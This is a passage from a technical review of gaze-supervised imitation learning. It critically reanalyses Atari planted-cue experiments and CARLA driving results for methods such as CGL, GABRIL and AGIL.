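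Even so, the CARLA weight is very small. The activation map and the gaze map both lie between 0 and 1, so their average squared difference can't exceed 1, and the weighted penalty can't exceed 0.0001. A steering error of 0.01 adds the same amount to the loss. Unless the code scales the losses differently from the formula, gaze has very little influence while the policy still makes noticeable errors. It could matter later in training, because a large network may be able to fit 71 minutes of driving almost perfectly in many different ways, and a weak penalty can then affect which one it learns. A weak penalty is much less likely to stop the policy from relying on a lamp that predicts the actions clearly better than the traffic light does.

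Biswas and colleagues got their best driving with a weight of 0.1 on the triplet loss. They also took a policy that had already learned to drive and measured how much its saliency overlapped with human gaze, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on the human drives with only the triplet loss, so that gaze was the sole objective, raised the overlap from 0.13 to 0.22, but the driving score fell from 7.01 to 0.42 out of 100. Training on the same drives with both the triplet loss and the action loss gave an overlap of 0.19 and a driving score of 4.82. Biswas and colleagues suggest that training only on the small human dataset made the policy forget some of what it knew. That could explain why driving got worse in both cases, but the gap between 0.42 and 4.82 comes from leaving out the action loss.

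When λ is too large, the policy's attention becomes more like a human's, but its actions get worse, even on the training data. With GABRIL or CGL, the activation map would closely follow the gaze map while the action loss stayed high. When λ is too small, the activation map looks like that of plain behaviour cloning, and switching the lamp on or off in a recorded image changes the action just as much.

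The action loss may rise slightly even when λ is not too large, because the lamp predicts the recorded actions. For the same reason, choosing λ by accuracy on held-out demonstrations tends to give a value that is too small. It is better to compare values of λ by running each policy in conditions where the lamp no longer helps, and to keep a separate set of conditions for the final test.

CGL uses a single number α to divide the objective, with (1 − α) on the action loss and α on the gaze loss. The seven values that Saran and colleagues tried run from 0.01 to 0.9, so the ratio of gaze weight to action weight ranges from about 0.01 to 9. They name the extensive tuning as a limitation, and they point out that for some problems a weighted sum may not find a good compromise at all. Suppose training could produce one of three policies, with these action and gaze losses:

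| Policy | Action loss | Gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 |

B has a lower weighted loss than A only if α is above 0.56, and a lower one than C only if α is below 0.44, so no value of α gives B the lowest weighted loss of the three. Saran and colleagues suggest a method that Platt and Barr published in 1988. The engineer sets a target for the gaze loss, and the method adjusts the weight on that loss during training until the network meets the target. This can reach compromises like B, but it adds a damping parameter that also needs tuning.

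## Testing for reliance on a planted cue in Atari games

Two groups have tested gaze losses on Atari games with the player's previous action printed on the screen, a design introduced by de Haan and colleagues. Saran and Short tested their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) on 20 games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with CGL and several other gaze methods on 15 games. Both papers report that gaze helps, but with the cue on the screen, CGL beat behaviour cloning (BC) by an average of 571% in Saran and Short's tests and only 0.8% in those of Banayeeanzade and colleagues.

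### CGL on 20 games

For their main BC experiment, Saran and Short trained on a single 15-minute Atari-HEAD recording per game and averaged each policy's score over 30 episodes. CGL beat BC in 19 of the 20 games, with an average improvement of 95.1%. With all 300 minutes of recordings per game, CGL beat BC in all 20, with an average improvement of 86.2%.

The paper defines improvement as the new score minus the baseline score, divided by the baseline score, so it can become very large when the baseline is close to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, BC scored 100 and CGL scored 1,200, an improvement of 1,100%. Without that game, the average improvement falls from 95.1% to 42%. The median, 47%, better describes CGL's typical improvement.

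They also added CGL to two other imitation methods. T-REX learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, then trains an agent on that reward. With 30 minutes of recordings, CGL improved it by an average of 390.4%, with a standard error of 203.5. The largest gain was 3,567% in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 to 36.67. That is still a very poor score, since plain BC reached 1,628 in the same game.

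The other method, behavioural cloning from observation, works out the demonstrator's actions from the images and then clones them. CGL improved it by 160.9% on average. But in several games the CGL policy got exactly the same score in all 30 episodes, such as 2,770 in Name This Game and 210 in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the policy does much the same thing whatever is on the screen, and so would ignore a planted cue along with everything else.

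### What the 571% average contains

For the planted-cue test, Saran and Short added the previous action to the recorded frames and retrained BC and CGL on 15 minutes of data. BC lost an average of 47.8% of its score and CGL lost 34.0%. These are some of the individual games:

| Game | BC | BC with cue | CGL | CGL with cue | CGL's gain over BC with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13,255.3 | 109.7 | 19,023.2 | 10,038.3 | +9,050.7% |
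| Alien | 1,575 | 73 | 2,044.7 | 439.3 | +501.8% |
| Berzerk | 330.7 | 101.7 | 366.7 | 322 | +216.6% |
| Enduro | 11.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 | +151.5% |
| Breakout | 2.2 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.4 | undefined |
| Seaquest | 194 | 182.7 | 216 | 182 | −0.4% |
| River Raid | 2,771.7 | 2,457 | 2,965.3 | 2,105 | −14.3% |
| Bank Heist | 86.3 | 22.3 | 143 | 15.3 | −31.4% |

The 571.1% is an average over 19 games, because BC scored zero in Breakout. Hero contributes 476 of the 571 percentage points, and without it the average is about 100%. CGL's median gain over BC is 49% with the cue and 47% without it, so adding the cue hardly increased its lead in a typical game.

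The average losses also depend heavily on Enduro, where CGL's score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 when the cue was present, which counts as a 97.6% improvement. Both scores are close to failure, since BC reached 386 with 300 minutes of data. Without Enduro, the average loss is 46.6% for BC and 40.9% for CGL, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 6.

The median loss is more favourable to CGL, at 23% against 57% for BC. But CGL kept a larger share of its score than BC in only 11 games and a smaller share in 8, and both lost everything in Montezuma's Revenge. If a coin toss decided each of the other 19 games, CGL would do at least this well about a third of the time. The benefit in Hero and Berzerk is large enough to take seriously, and it's reasonable to think that CGL reduced reliance on the cue there, but the evidence that it does so across Atari games is weak.

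Some of the variation is probably noise. BC scored 21.5% higher with the cue in Centipede and 15.0% higher in Name This Game. The previous action might be slightly useful to a policy that sees only one frame. But each score also seems to come from a single trained policy, and another training run could have produced a different score.

### GABRIL's comparison on 15 games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues reduced this noise by training eight policies for each method, game and condition, and testing each with 100 random seeds, so each score averages 800 episodes. They measured improvement with the same formula as Saran and Short.

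The table gives the average gain over BC in each condition. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, is the average retained score (score with the cue divided by score without it).

| Method | Gain without cue | Gain with cue | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| ViSaRL (gaze map as an extra channel) | −11.8% | −1.4% | 78% |
| AGIL (second, masked pathway) | 3.5% | 8.0% | 74% |
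| Triplet loss | 1.3% | 0.6% | 70% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 70% |
| GRIL (predicts gaze and action) | 5.2% | 12.8% | 75% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 75% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |

GABRIL had the largest average gain of the gaze methods both with and without the cue, although no method was best in every game. For example, gaze-modulated dropout did better than GABRIL in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down in both conditions.

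The paper's abstract gives a much larger number, describing GABRIL's improvement over BC as "around 179%" more than that of other methods. This figure compares one improvement with another. If a rival method beat BC by 10% and GABRIL beat BC by 27.9%, GABRIL's improvement would be 179% larger, but its score would be only 16% higher than the rival's. In this example, a reader who took 179% as the gain over BC would overestimate it more than sixfold.

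It is also unclear which methods the 179% figure compares. With the cue, GABRIL's average gain is 51% larger than that of gaze-modulated dropout and 112% larger than GRIL's. Without the cue, it is 35% and 150% larger. GABRIL's average gain is not 179% larger than any single competitor's in either of the two results tables.

### Why the two CGL results disagree

| | Saran and Short | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
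|---|---|---|
| Recordings per game | 15 or 300 minutes | About 77 minutes on average |
| Episodes behind each score | 30 | 800 |
| CGL's mean gain without cue | 95.1% (15 minutes) | 1.4% |
| CGL's median gain without cue | 47% | 0.1% |
| CGL's mean gain with cue | 571.1% | 0.8% |
| Mean gain without cue, 11 shared games | 45% | 1.8% |

The choice of games explains part of the difference. The two studies share 11 games, which don't include Hero or Montezuma's Revenge. On the shared games, CGL's gain in the first study drops to 45%, still far above the second study's 1.8%. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the rest, because CGL's gain was similar with 15 and 300 minutes of data, and the second study's average amount lies between those.

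Both studies calculate improvement with the same formula, but it is more sensitive in the first, where several baseline scores are close to zero. No policy failed completely in the second study, and its lowest baseline scores are in Breakout and Freeway, where scores are always small.

CGL seems to mostly help policies that would otherwise play badly, perhaps because a stronger baseline leaves less for gaze to improve. With 300 minutes of Atari-HEAD data, BC scored higher than the second study's BC in six of the shared games and lower in the other five. CGL's average gain was 29% in those six games and 119% in the other five. The two studies' scores are only roughly comparable because they used different game settings. For example, the second study's games had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the last action instead of taking the new one.

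Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that BC did poorly on Atari-HEAD and suspected that the dataset's players were not good enough. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) also reports low scores for BC trained on one Atari-HEAD player's recordings, with 306 in Asterix and 139 in Seaquest. Saran and Short got 285 and 194 with their 15-minute recordings, while BC on GABRIL's recordings scored 645 and 506.

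The cloned policies' low scores in Asterix and Seaquest probably come from cloning and not from weak play by the humans, since small errors can take a policy into situations that the players never reached. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how people look around an Atari screen, lists human scores from Atari-HEAD of 135,000 in Asterix and 64,710 in Seaquest, compared with 6,012 and 5,286 for DQN, a standard reinforcement learning agent. Even if the human scores are the players' best and not their typical ones, they are hundreds of times higher than the cloned policies' scores.

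The rerun also shows that a gaze method's ranking can easily change. AGIL scored below BC in Asterix (228 against 306) and Freeway (29.0 against 29.7) but above it in Seaquest (193 against 139). Prabhakar and colleagues did not test CGL.

Tuning may have made the first result look better than it was. Saran and Short chose CGL's weight from seven values, whereas BC has no such weight. Suppose gaze made no difference in Alien, and they picked the weight using the same game scores they reported. The seven policies' average scores would still differ by chance, and the best would on average be about 1.35 standard errors above the true score. BC's standard error in Alien was 176.8, so that is about 239 points, or 15% of BC's score. The reported gain was 29.8%.

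Tuning could also have hurt CGL in the second study. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the competing methods too, but they used one weight for GABRIL across all the Atari games. If they did the same for CGL, the weight may have suited some games and not others. In robot experiments, Pani and colleagues found that their gaze loss beat the baseline on every task with a weight of 0.001 but fell below it with a weight of 10.

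The most likely explanation is a combination of these. CGL probably helps weak policies trained on Atari-HEAD, but selection and noise exaggerate the gain. The second study's near-zero result is more precise because it used eight training runs, but it comes from a rival method's developers, who had less reason to get the best performance from CGL. Training both methods on both sets of recordings, with the same tuning budget and several training runs, would show how much each factor matters.

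### How much of its score each policy keeps

Gaining 27.1% over BC with the cue doesn't mean that GABRIL reduced reliance on the cue by that much, because it was already 13.0% better without it. The retained score separates the two. These are the figures for each game:

| Game | GABRIL's gain over BC without cue | BC's retained score | GABRIL's retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 13% | 72% | 73% |
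| Assault | −3% | 74% | 81% |
| Asterix | 9% | 80% | 98% |
| Breakout | 21% | 74% | 96% |
| Chopper Command | 9% | 75% | 83% |
| Demon Attack | 53% | 36% | 39% |
| Enduro | −1% | 91% | 97% |
| Freeway | 1% | 99% | 101% |
| Frostbite | 14% | 60% | 85% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2% | 73% | 82% |
| Phoenix | 31% | 57% | 53% |
| Qbert | 8% | 42% | 63% |
| Road Runner | −3% | 70% | 72% |
| Seaquest | 33% | 80% | 84% |
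| Up'n Down | 11% | 75% | 68% |
| Average | 13% | 70% | 78% |

GABRIL keeps a larger share than BC in 13 of the 15 games. If each game were a coin toss, GABRIL would come out ahead in 13 or more about once in 270 tries, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Some differences are tiny, though, such as 72% against 73% in Alien.

For any game, GABRIL's score relative to BC with the cue is the product of two ratios:

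(GABRIL with cue) / (BC with cue) = (GABRIL without) / (BC without) × (GABRIL's retained score) / (BC's retained score)

In Qbert, GABRIL scored 8% more than BC without the cue and kept 1.51 times as large a share of its score when the cue was added, which gives it a 62% lead with the cue (1.08 × 1.51 ≈ 1.62). Nearly all of that lead therefore comes from a smaller drop in score. In Demon Attack, GABRIL's lead with the cue was about the same size (1.53 × 1.08 ≈ 1.66), but most of it was already there without the cue, and both policies lost more than 60% of their scores when the cue was added.

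In Phoenix and Up'n Down, by contrast, GABRIL's lead over BC shrank when the cue was added. It fell from 31% to 22% in Phoenix and from 11% to almost nothing in Up'n Down, where the two methods scored 4,273.8 and 4,270.2 with the cue.

Averaging the ratios across games with geometric means, so that they still multiply, gives 1.12 × 1.12 ≈ 1.25. About half of GABRIL's advantage with the cue therefore comes from better play in general, and about half from losing less performance when the cue is present.

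This split is only approximate evidence about reliance. Better play without the planted cue may itself come from ignoring spurious cues already in the game, so the second half may understate the effect. A policy can also retain more of its score for reasons unrelated to ignoring the cue, so high retention is a good sign only when the score without the cue is also high. ViSaRL retained 78%, as much as GABRIL, but scored worse than BC in both conditions. Its scores were already low in games such as Breakout, where it scored 1.6 without the cue and 1.3 with it.

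GABRIL passes that check on average, so it probably reduces reliance on this kind of cue modestly. It doesn't eliminate that reliance, since the average policy still loses more than a fifth of its score.

### Less gaze data, and methods in combination

Recording gaze costs more than recording actions alone, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained GABRIL on Demon Attack and Seaquest using all the demonstrations but gaze for only some of them. They report that it performs reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data. If the recordings for these games were of average length, that is about 15 minutes of gaze per game.

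A small amount of gaze data could be enough because the network applies the same convolutional filters to every frame. If the gaze loss makes a filter respond less to the printed symbol in one frame, the filter responds less to it in the others too. But Demon Attack and Seaquest are the two games where GABRIL gained most over BC without the cue (53% and 33%), so 20% may not be enough in other games. The charts of these results show standard deviations divided by five, so the spread between policies is five times as wide as it looks.

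GABRIL changes only the training loss, so it is easy to combine with other methods. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried it with gaze-modulated dropout and with OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and doesn't use gaze.

| Method | Gain without cue | Gain with cue | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL alone | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout + GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 77% |
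| OREO alone | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |

Without the cue, combining GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout gives almost the sum of their separate gains (13.0 + 9.6 = 22.6). With the cue, the combination gains only 32.7%, compared with a sum of 45.0%. This suggests the two methods partly remove the same reliance on the cue. Compared with GABRIL alone, both combinations mostly improve general play, and neither retains more of its score when the cue is added.

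Combining GABRIL with dropout can also do worse than GABRIL alone. In Demon Attack with the cue, GABRIL scored 436.7 and the combination scored 313.4. The combination also needs predicted gaze when the policy plays.

OREO is a useful comparison because it matches GABRIL without the cue but scores much lower when the cue is present. Adding GABRIL to OREO raised the retained score from 69% to 76%, which is further evidence that the gaze loss reduces reliance on the cue as well as improving play.

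### Why the corner symbol is an easy test

The printed symbol suits gaze methods unusually well. It is always in the same place, it doesn't overlap with anything the player needs to see, and the players never saw it because the researchers added it after they had played. GABRIL's gaze map is close to zero at the symbol in nearly every frame, so the loss pushes the network away from it.

Success here is therefore weak evidence that gaze would help with cues on or beside the object the player is watching. A harder test could use Breakout, where players follow the ball. The game has four basic actions (do nothing, fire, left and right), so the researchers could draw the ball at one of four brightness levels to show the previous action. The ball's position would still be the real cause of the player's next move, and its brightness would be the spurious cue. The gaze map would give both the same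 weight, so a gaze loss would probably help the policy find the ball without stopping it from using the brightness.

Between those extremes, they could place the usual symbol at fixed distances from the ball. If the width of GABRIL's gaze spot is measured in the pixels of the policy's image, the symbol would get 61% of the peak weight at 15 pixels from the ball, 14% at 30 and 1% at 45. If gaze reduces the reliance, GABRIL's advantage should grow as the symbol moves away from the ball. If the advantage stays the same at every distance, something else about the training is probably responsible for it.

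Another version would show the symbol to the players while their play is recorded. They might glance at it, especially at first. Measuring the share of gaze samples that land on it would test the assumption that spurious cues don't attract gaze.

The experiment should measure reliance on the symbol directly, as well as the game score. The researchers could change the symbol from "left" to "right" in recorded frames and count how often the policy changes its action. If, for example, BC changed its action in 40% of frames and a gaze-trained policy in 10%, gaze would have reduced reliance on the symbol even if their game scores were equal. These counts would also help explain results like the one for Phoenix, where a lower retained score might mean that the policy relies more on the symbol or only that the same mistakes are harder to recover from.

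A fair test also has to include something important that players rarely look at, because a method that suppresses everything away from the gaze could pass every test above and still play badly. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict players' actions in all 20 Atari-HEAD games with different information removed. They measured accuracy as the margin over always guessing the most common action. Blanking everything more than about 6 degrees from the gaze point, which leaves roughly 9% of the screen, cut this margin by 35% to 44%, while removing the gaze maps cut it by only 2% to 3%.

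In about 23% of game states, the networks were about 85% accurate with the whole screen and less than 40% accurate without the periphery. The players may have been using peripheral vision, or remembering something they had looked at earlier. But a network that predicts actions can use spurious cues as well as real ones. If someone had printed the previous action in the corner of the screen, it would have counted as peripheral information in this experiment. So the 35% to 44% may overstate how much players used the rest of the screen.

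Seaquest offers a simple way to check whether a gaze loss suppresses real causes along with spurious ones. The player's submarine has a limited air supply, shown by a gauge at the bottom of the screen, and has to surface before it runs out. Players need to glance at the gauge only occasionally, so its average gaze weight is low. Researchers could count how often each policy runs out of air. If a gaze-trained policy ignores the printed symbol but runs out of air more often than BC, its gaze loss has suppressed the gauge as well as the symbol.

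Other Atari tests change the game without planting a cue. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks areas of the screen to create confounded versions of 12 games. If the demonstrator can see those areas and the policy can't, this tests how the policy handles missing information, which gaze is poorly suited to supply. Prabhakar and colleagues trained policies on Seaquest recordings with at most one or two objects of each type, then tested them with more. BC, AGIL and a masked version of BC all scored below 200 points.

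Their own method did better. It turns each frame into facts such as "an enemy is close to the player", weights each fact by how much predicted gaze falls on the objects involved, and chooses actions with hand-written rules. It also beat a version of itself without gaze. But this kind of policy would pass the corner-symbol test with or without gaze, because none of its rules would refer to the symbol. Testing it would require a planted cue that the rules can express, such as an extra enemy whose position depends on the player's last action.

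The researchers should tune the gaze loss's weight with one cue and run the final test with another. For instance, they could tune with the corner symbol and test with the ball's brightness.

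## Testing in simulated driving

In the Atari tests, the planted cue is one symbol in a known corner of the screen. A driving policy can pick up many more cues, such as the car in front, the shadows or the appearance of a particular junction, and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether gaze helps in driving by changing the road or the weather and comparing scores, which shows how well a policy performs under new conditions but not which cue it was using.

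### Highways and recorded video

Chen and colleagues tested gaze-modulated dropout in TORCS, an open-source highway simulator. The driving network learned from about 40,000 images, recorded over three drives on each of two tracks. The gaze predictor learned from about 3,500 images of the same tracks. The comparison policies used ordinary dropout or dropout guided by a fixed blob in the centre of the image. The blob is a good control because highway drivers mostly look at the road ahead. If it worked as well as gaze, the benefit would come from ignoring the edges of the image, and eye tracking would be unnecessary.

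In the comparison of recorded and predicted gaze by Liu, Chen and colleagues, described earlier, gaze-modulated dropout also lowered the steering error on unfamiliar tracks. Because the scenery was new, this is some evidence that the policy wasn't steering by landmarks. But the error measures how far the policy's steering is from a human's, so a cue that works on every track, as the brake lamp does, would still lower it.

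Biswas and colleagues list other weaknesses of this early work. The data aren't public, and highway driving is mostly lane keeping with an occasional overtake. The drivers sat in front of a 23-inch screen and couldn't turn their heads to change the view.

In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict a car's speed from the whole video frame at low resolution, plus high-resolution patches from where a second model predicted that a human driver would look. The network had lower test errors than versions given patches from the centre of the frame, patches from random places or no patches. Random patches were worse than none, which suggests that extra detail from the wrong place distracts the network.

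This is good evidence that predicted gaze falls on useful parts of a street scene. It is weaker evidence about causal confusion, because the network predicted speeds and never controlled a car. The low-resolution view also covers the whole frame, so a large or bright spurious cue would still reach the network.

### A policy that got stuck at red lights

Biswas and colleagues started from a CARLA driving policy with a known fault. Learning by Cheating (2020) trains this policy in two stages. A teacher network first learns to drive from an overhead map of the true surroundings. A second network then learns to copy the teacher from three camera images and a heat map marking the next point on the route.

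One of its developers wrote that the network "has some issues with starting/stopping". Biswas and colleagues saw it run red lights, stay stopped after the light turned green, and start at a red light when opposing traffic moved. The trouble seemed to occur mainly when no other vehicles were around, perhaps because the policy used them as a cue to start.

An earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2022), reports that much of the saliency that was not on the base of the traffic light lay on the heat map of the next route point. The human drivers followed road signs and never saw that heat map, so their gaze can't show how much the policy should depend on it.

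Other developers have dealt with stuck cars more directly. The Transfuser policy gives the car a small push if it hasn't moved for 55 seconds, with a safety rule that stops it if the laser scanner detects something in front. This gets the car moving but doesn't change what the policy relies on. PlanT reads the state of the traffic light from the simulator, which isn't possible on a real road.

Biswas and colleagues trained the policy further, using the triplet loss on gaze recorded during 70 minutes of human driving. The original training data came from a rule-based program that drove for much longer, though the paper gives its total as "upwards of 350 minutes" in one place and about 600 in another. In runs that mixed the two kinds of data, the gaze loss applied only to the human drives.

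The test was Longest6, a set of 36 routes in six simulated towns. Each route had its own combination of weather and daylight, and two of the towns were new to the policy. The overlap column shows how closely the policy's saliency map matched the driver's gaze map, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Further training | Driving data | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
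| None | – | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Gaze loss only | Human | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Action and gaze losses | Human | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Action loss only | Human and program | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Action and gaze losses | Human and program | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Action loss, with gaze loss on rule-generated gaze | Program | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained on mixed data, because they differ only in the gaze loss. Adding it raised the score by 1.8 points, or 23%, and the overlap from 0.12 to 0.18, as expected if gaze corrected some of the policy's misplaced reliance.

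The evidence is thin because the table gives one score per policy and no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point difference another training run would reproduce. All the scores are also very low, with the best policies at about 10 out of 100. A car would get that score if it completed half of a route and lost four fifths of its score to infractions.

The gain from adding human drives without gaze data varied between tests. In the workshop paper, which used 26 other routes in three towns, adding them raised the score by 24%, from 16.4 to 20.28. On Longest6, the same kind of change raised the score by only 11%. The 23% gain from gaze is therefore no larger than the gain from extra data alone on another set of routes.

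The driving score also doesn't show whether the original fault improved, because a policy can gain points by staying in its lane or hitting fewer cars. In the workshop paper, Biswas and colleagues planned to examine the stopping and starting problem after gaze training. The full paper has pictures of saliency moving towards traffic lights and the space ahead of the car, but no count of red lights run or green lights at which the car stayed still. Those counts would have been the best evidence for the claim about causal confusion.

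### The closest match to human gaze drove worst

The policy trained with the gaze loss alone had the highest overlap, 0.22, but scored almost as low as possible. Even this overlap is modest. If the two maps cover equal areas, about 36% of each lies inside the other, compared with 23% before the extra training.

Biswas and colleagues measured the overlap on the routes of the human drives that the gaze-trained policies had learned from. They don't mention holding any drives out of training, so the overlap may be lower in new places.

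The gaze loss fails by itself because it rewards a network for responding to the traffic light, whatever the response is. A policy that accelerates at red and brakes at green would satisfy the loss. In the workshop test, the gaze loss alone also lowered the score, from 16.4 to 5.41. Training on the human drives with the action loss alone gave a similar score, 4.93, so part of the drop comes from training on so little human data.

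An engineer should therefore not choose between policies by how closely their saliency matches human gaze. Measuring the overlap is useful for checking that the gaze loss changed the saliency, but only driving tests can show whether the change helped.

### Gaze generated by rules

The best score in the table came from gaze generated by a small program, which picked one object at a time for a simulated driver to look at and updated its choice twice a second. The chance of staying on the same object started at 99% and fell by one percentage point at each step. When the program moved on, it had an 80% chance of choosing the most important object in view, and otherwise chose one of the others at random. In order of importance, the objects were the car in front, a pedestrian, a stop sign, a traffic light, the vanishing point and an oncoming vehicle. The program also moved on if the object left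 the view or was more than 20 metres away.

Under these rules, about half of all looks would last at least 5.5 seconds if uninterrupted, whereas human fixations usually last a fraction of a second. The simulated driver therefore stares at a few listed objects and never looks at a billboard. Biswas and colleagues call this a "cleaner" stand-in for the causes of driving than real gaze, which may well be why the simulated gaze worked.

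But the rule-based program drove the set with rule-generated gaze, while people drove the human set, which was the same size. The original training data also came from that program, so the policy was less likely to forget what it had learned. Biswas and colleagues didn't train a policy on the same drives without the gaze, so the table can't show how much of the gain from 7.01 to 10.76 the gaze caused. The lead over the best policy with human gaze is also only 1.15 points.

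The overlap with human gaze stayed at 0.13. If the gain is real, the policy became better at driving without becoming more like a human in what it responded to.

The rules also require someone to decide in advance which objects matter, such as pedestrians but not billboards, and gaze was meant to help with that question. The program also needed the exact position and type of every object, which only a simulator provides. Gaze is more useful where nobody can list the relevant objects in advance. On ordinary roads, six kinds of object already cover a lot of what a driver needs to notice, and object detectors can find most of them.

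The three-page version of the paper that Biswas and colleagues published in 2024 leaves out the gaze-only and rule-generated rows, so its readers see only that gaze raised both the score and the overlap.

### GABRIL's driving results

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained one policy per method on all 200 drives from their ten CARLA tasks, which they chose for their risk of causal confusion. They then tested the policies on 40 sampled routes. Some were from the training data with a different random seed, and others were new, with different weather and lighting. They report that GABRIL outperformed behaviour cloning by 8.2% on the seen routes and 8.5% on the unseen ones, a larger improvement than any other method they compared.

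Those figures, 8.2 and 8.5, could be percentages of the baseline's score or points on the 0 to 100 scale, since the paper gives the driving score in percent. A later experiment on the same recordings suggests that they are points. In *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), Gong, Bahrani and colleagues measured driving scores of 47.83 for behaviour cloning and 55.23 for GABRIL on seen routes, a gap of 7.4 points. On unseen routes the scores were 12.20 and 19.94, a gap of 7.7 points. These gaps are close to 8.2 and 8.5, but as percentages of the baseline they would be 15% and 63%.

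The difference between an 8.5-point gain and an 8.5% gain matters most on unseen routes. On a score of about 12, a gain of 8.5 points would be a large improvement, while a gain of 8.5% would be only about one point.

In CARLA, GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning is 76% larger than that of other methods, according to the abstract. Like the 179% figure for Atari, this compares gains rather than scores. If GABRIL's average gain is about 8.4 points, the next best method gained about 4.7. Banayeeanzade and colleagues name the triplet method as the next best, so their results also give that method some support on a different set of routes.

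The researchers trained only one policy per method, so any error bar on these results can only cover differences between test drives, not how much the score would change if they trained the method again. In Atari, they trained eight policies per game to measure that variation.

Gong and colleagues report standard errors for their own method of 3.9 points on seen routes and 2.8 on unseen ones, from 20 test drives each. If behaviour cloning and GABRIL vary about as much, the standard error of the gap between them is about 5.5 points on seen routes and 4.0 on unseen ones. The measured gaps are then 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Every method drove the same routes, so a route-by-route comparison might be more precise.

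On the project page, Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer activation maps from a left turn as evidence that GABRIL changed what the policy uses. The behaviour cloning map is bright on the side road's traffic lights, while GABRIL's is bright on the oncoming cars and the light ahead. They call the first "a clear sign of causal confusion". It may be, since the side road's lights tend to change when the driver's own light does, and could predict her actions without causing them. But GABRIL is trained to make its activation map resemble human gaze, so its map is weak evidence of how the policy decides. Changing the side road's lights in the simulator and checking whether the car behaves differently would show whether each policy relies on them.

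### What new roads and weather test

The ten training routes average about 21 seconds of driving, and each appears 20 times in the data. On such short routes, a policy can learn many details that have nothing to do with driving. For example, if a pedestrian always steps out beside the same parked van, braking at the van works on every recorded drive. On a new route without the van, a policy that learned to brake for the pedestrian should do better than one that learned to brake at the van.

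This test is useful because it removes many cues at once, including ones nobody thought of. But it also changes the shape of the junctions, the traffic and the look of the road, so a policy that relies on no spurious cues could still do badly for lack of experience. When behaviour cloning falls from 47.83 to 12.20, it is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from spurious cues.

Some cues also remain predictive when the town and weather change. Opposing traffic still starts moving at a green light, so a policy that waits for that traffic to move may keep much of its score on new roads. The brake lamp would also remain predictive if the camera could see it.

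### A brake light in the picture

Gong and colleagues added such a lamp to GABRIL's recordings by drawing icons along the top of each frame to show the previous action. A red circle represented the brake light, and an arrow showed the steering direction, with more or less thickness depending on the throttle. They trained eight methods with and without the icons and tested each on ten familiar routes and ten new ones, with two random seeds per route. The retained scores in this table are their results with the icons divided by their results without them.

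| Method | Seen routes, no cue | Seen routes, cue | Retained | New routes, no cue | New routes, cue | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.83 | 32.77 | 69% | 12.20 | 8.83 | 72% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 39.46 | 32.51 | 82% | 11.87 | 9.19 | 77% |
| ViSaRL | 44.52 | 35.57 | 80% | 9.96 | 15.26 | 153% |
| GRIL | 50.08 | 44.31 | 88% | 21.93 | 16.62 | 76% |
| AGIL | 53.89 | 33.90 | 63% | 28.71 | 21.87 | 76% |
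| GABRIL | 55.23 | 40.66 | 74% | 19.94 | 19.72 | 99% |
| GABRIL + dropout | 42.34 | 38.08 | 90% | 22.43 | 12.60 | 56% |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.36 | 44.73 | 72% | 30.17 | 26.76 | 89% |

Adding the icons lowered behaviour cloning's score by about 30% on both sets of routes. The six methods that use human gaze (all except behaviour cloning and AutoFocus-IL) beat behaviour cloning in 11 of 12 comparisons with the icons and in 7 of 12 without them. Gaze therefore seems to help more consistently when a known spurious cue is present, which fits the idea that it reduces reliance on the cue.

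The result for GABRIL is less clear. GABRIL kept 99% of its score on new routes but only 74% on seen ones, not much more than behaviour cloning's 69%. The scores are so noisy that the true figure could lie anywhere between 74% and 99%. For example, ViSaRL scored five points higher with the icons than without them on new routes, which is hard to explain except by chance.

AGIL scored well without the icons but lost the most on seen routes with them, as one would expect from its unmasked pathway. On new routes it kept about as much of its score as GRIL, so the pattern isn't consistent.

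The ranking of the methods also changed from the earlier experiment. GABRIL had been the best gaze method on unseen routes, but here AGIL, GRIL and GABRIL combined with dropout all beat it on new routes without the icons. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so poor tuning of GABRIL probably doesn't explain the change. GABRIL combined with dropout, the strongest gaze method in Atari, did worse than GABRIL alone in three of the four driving tests.

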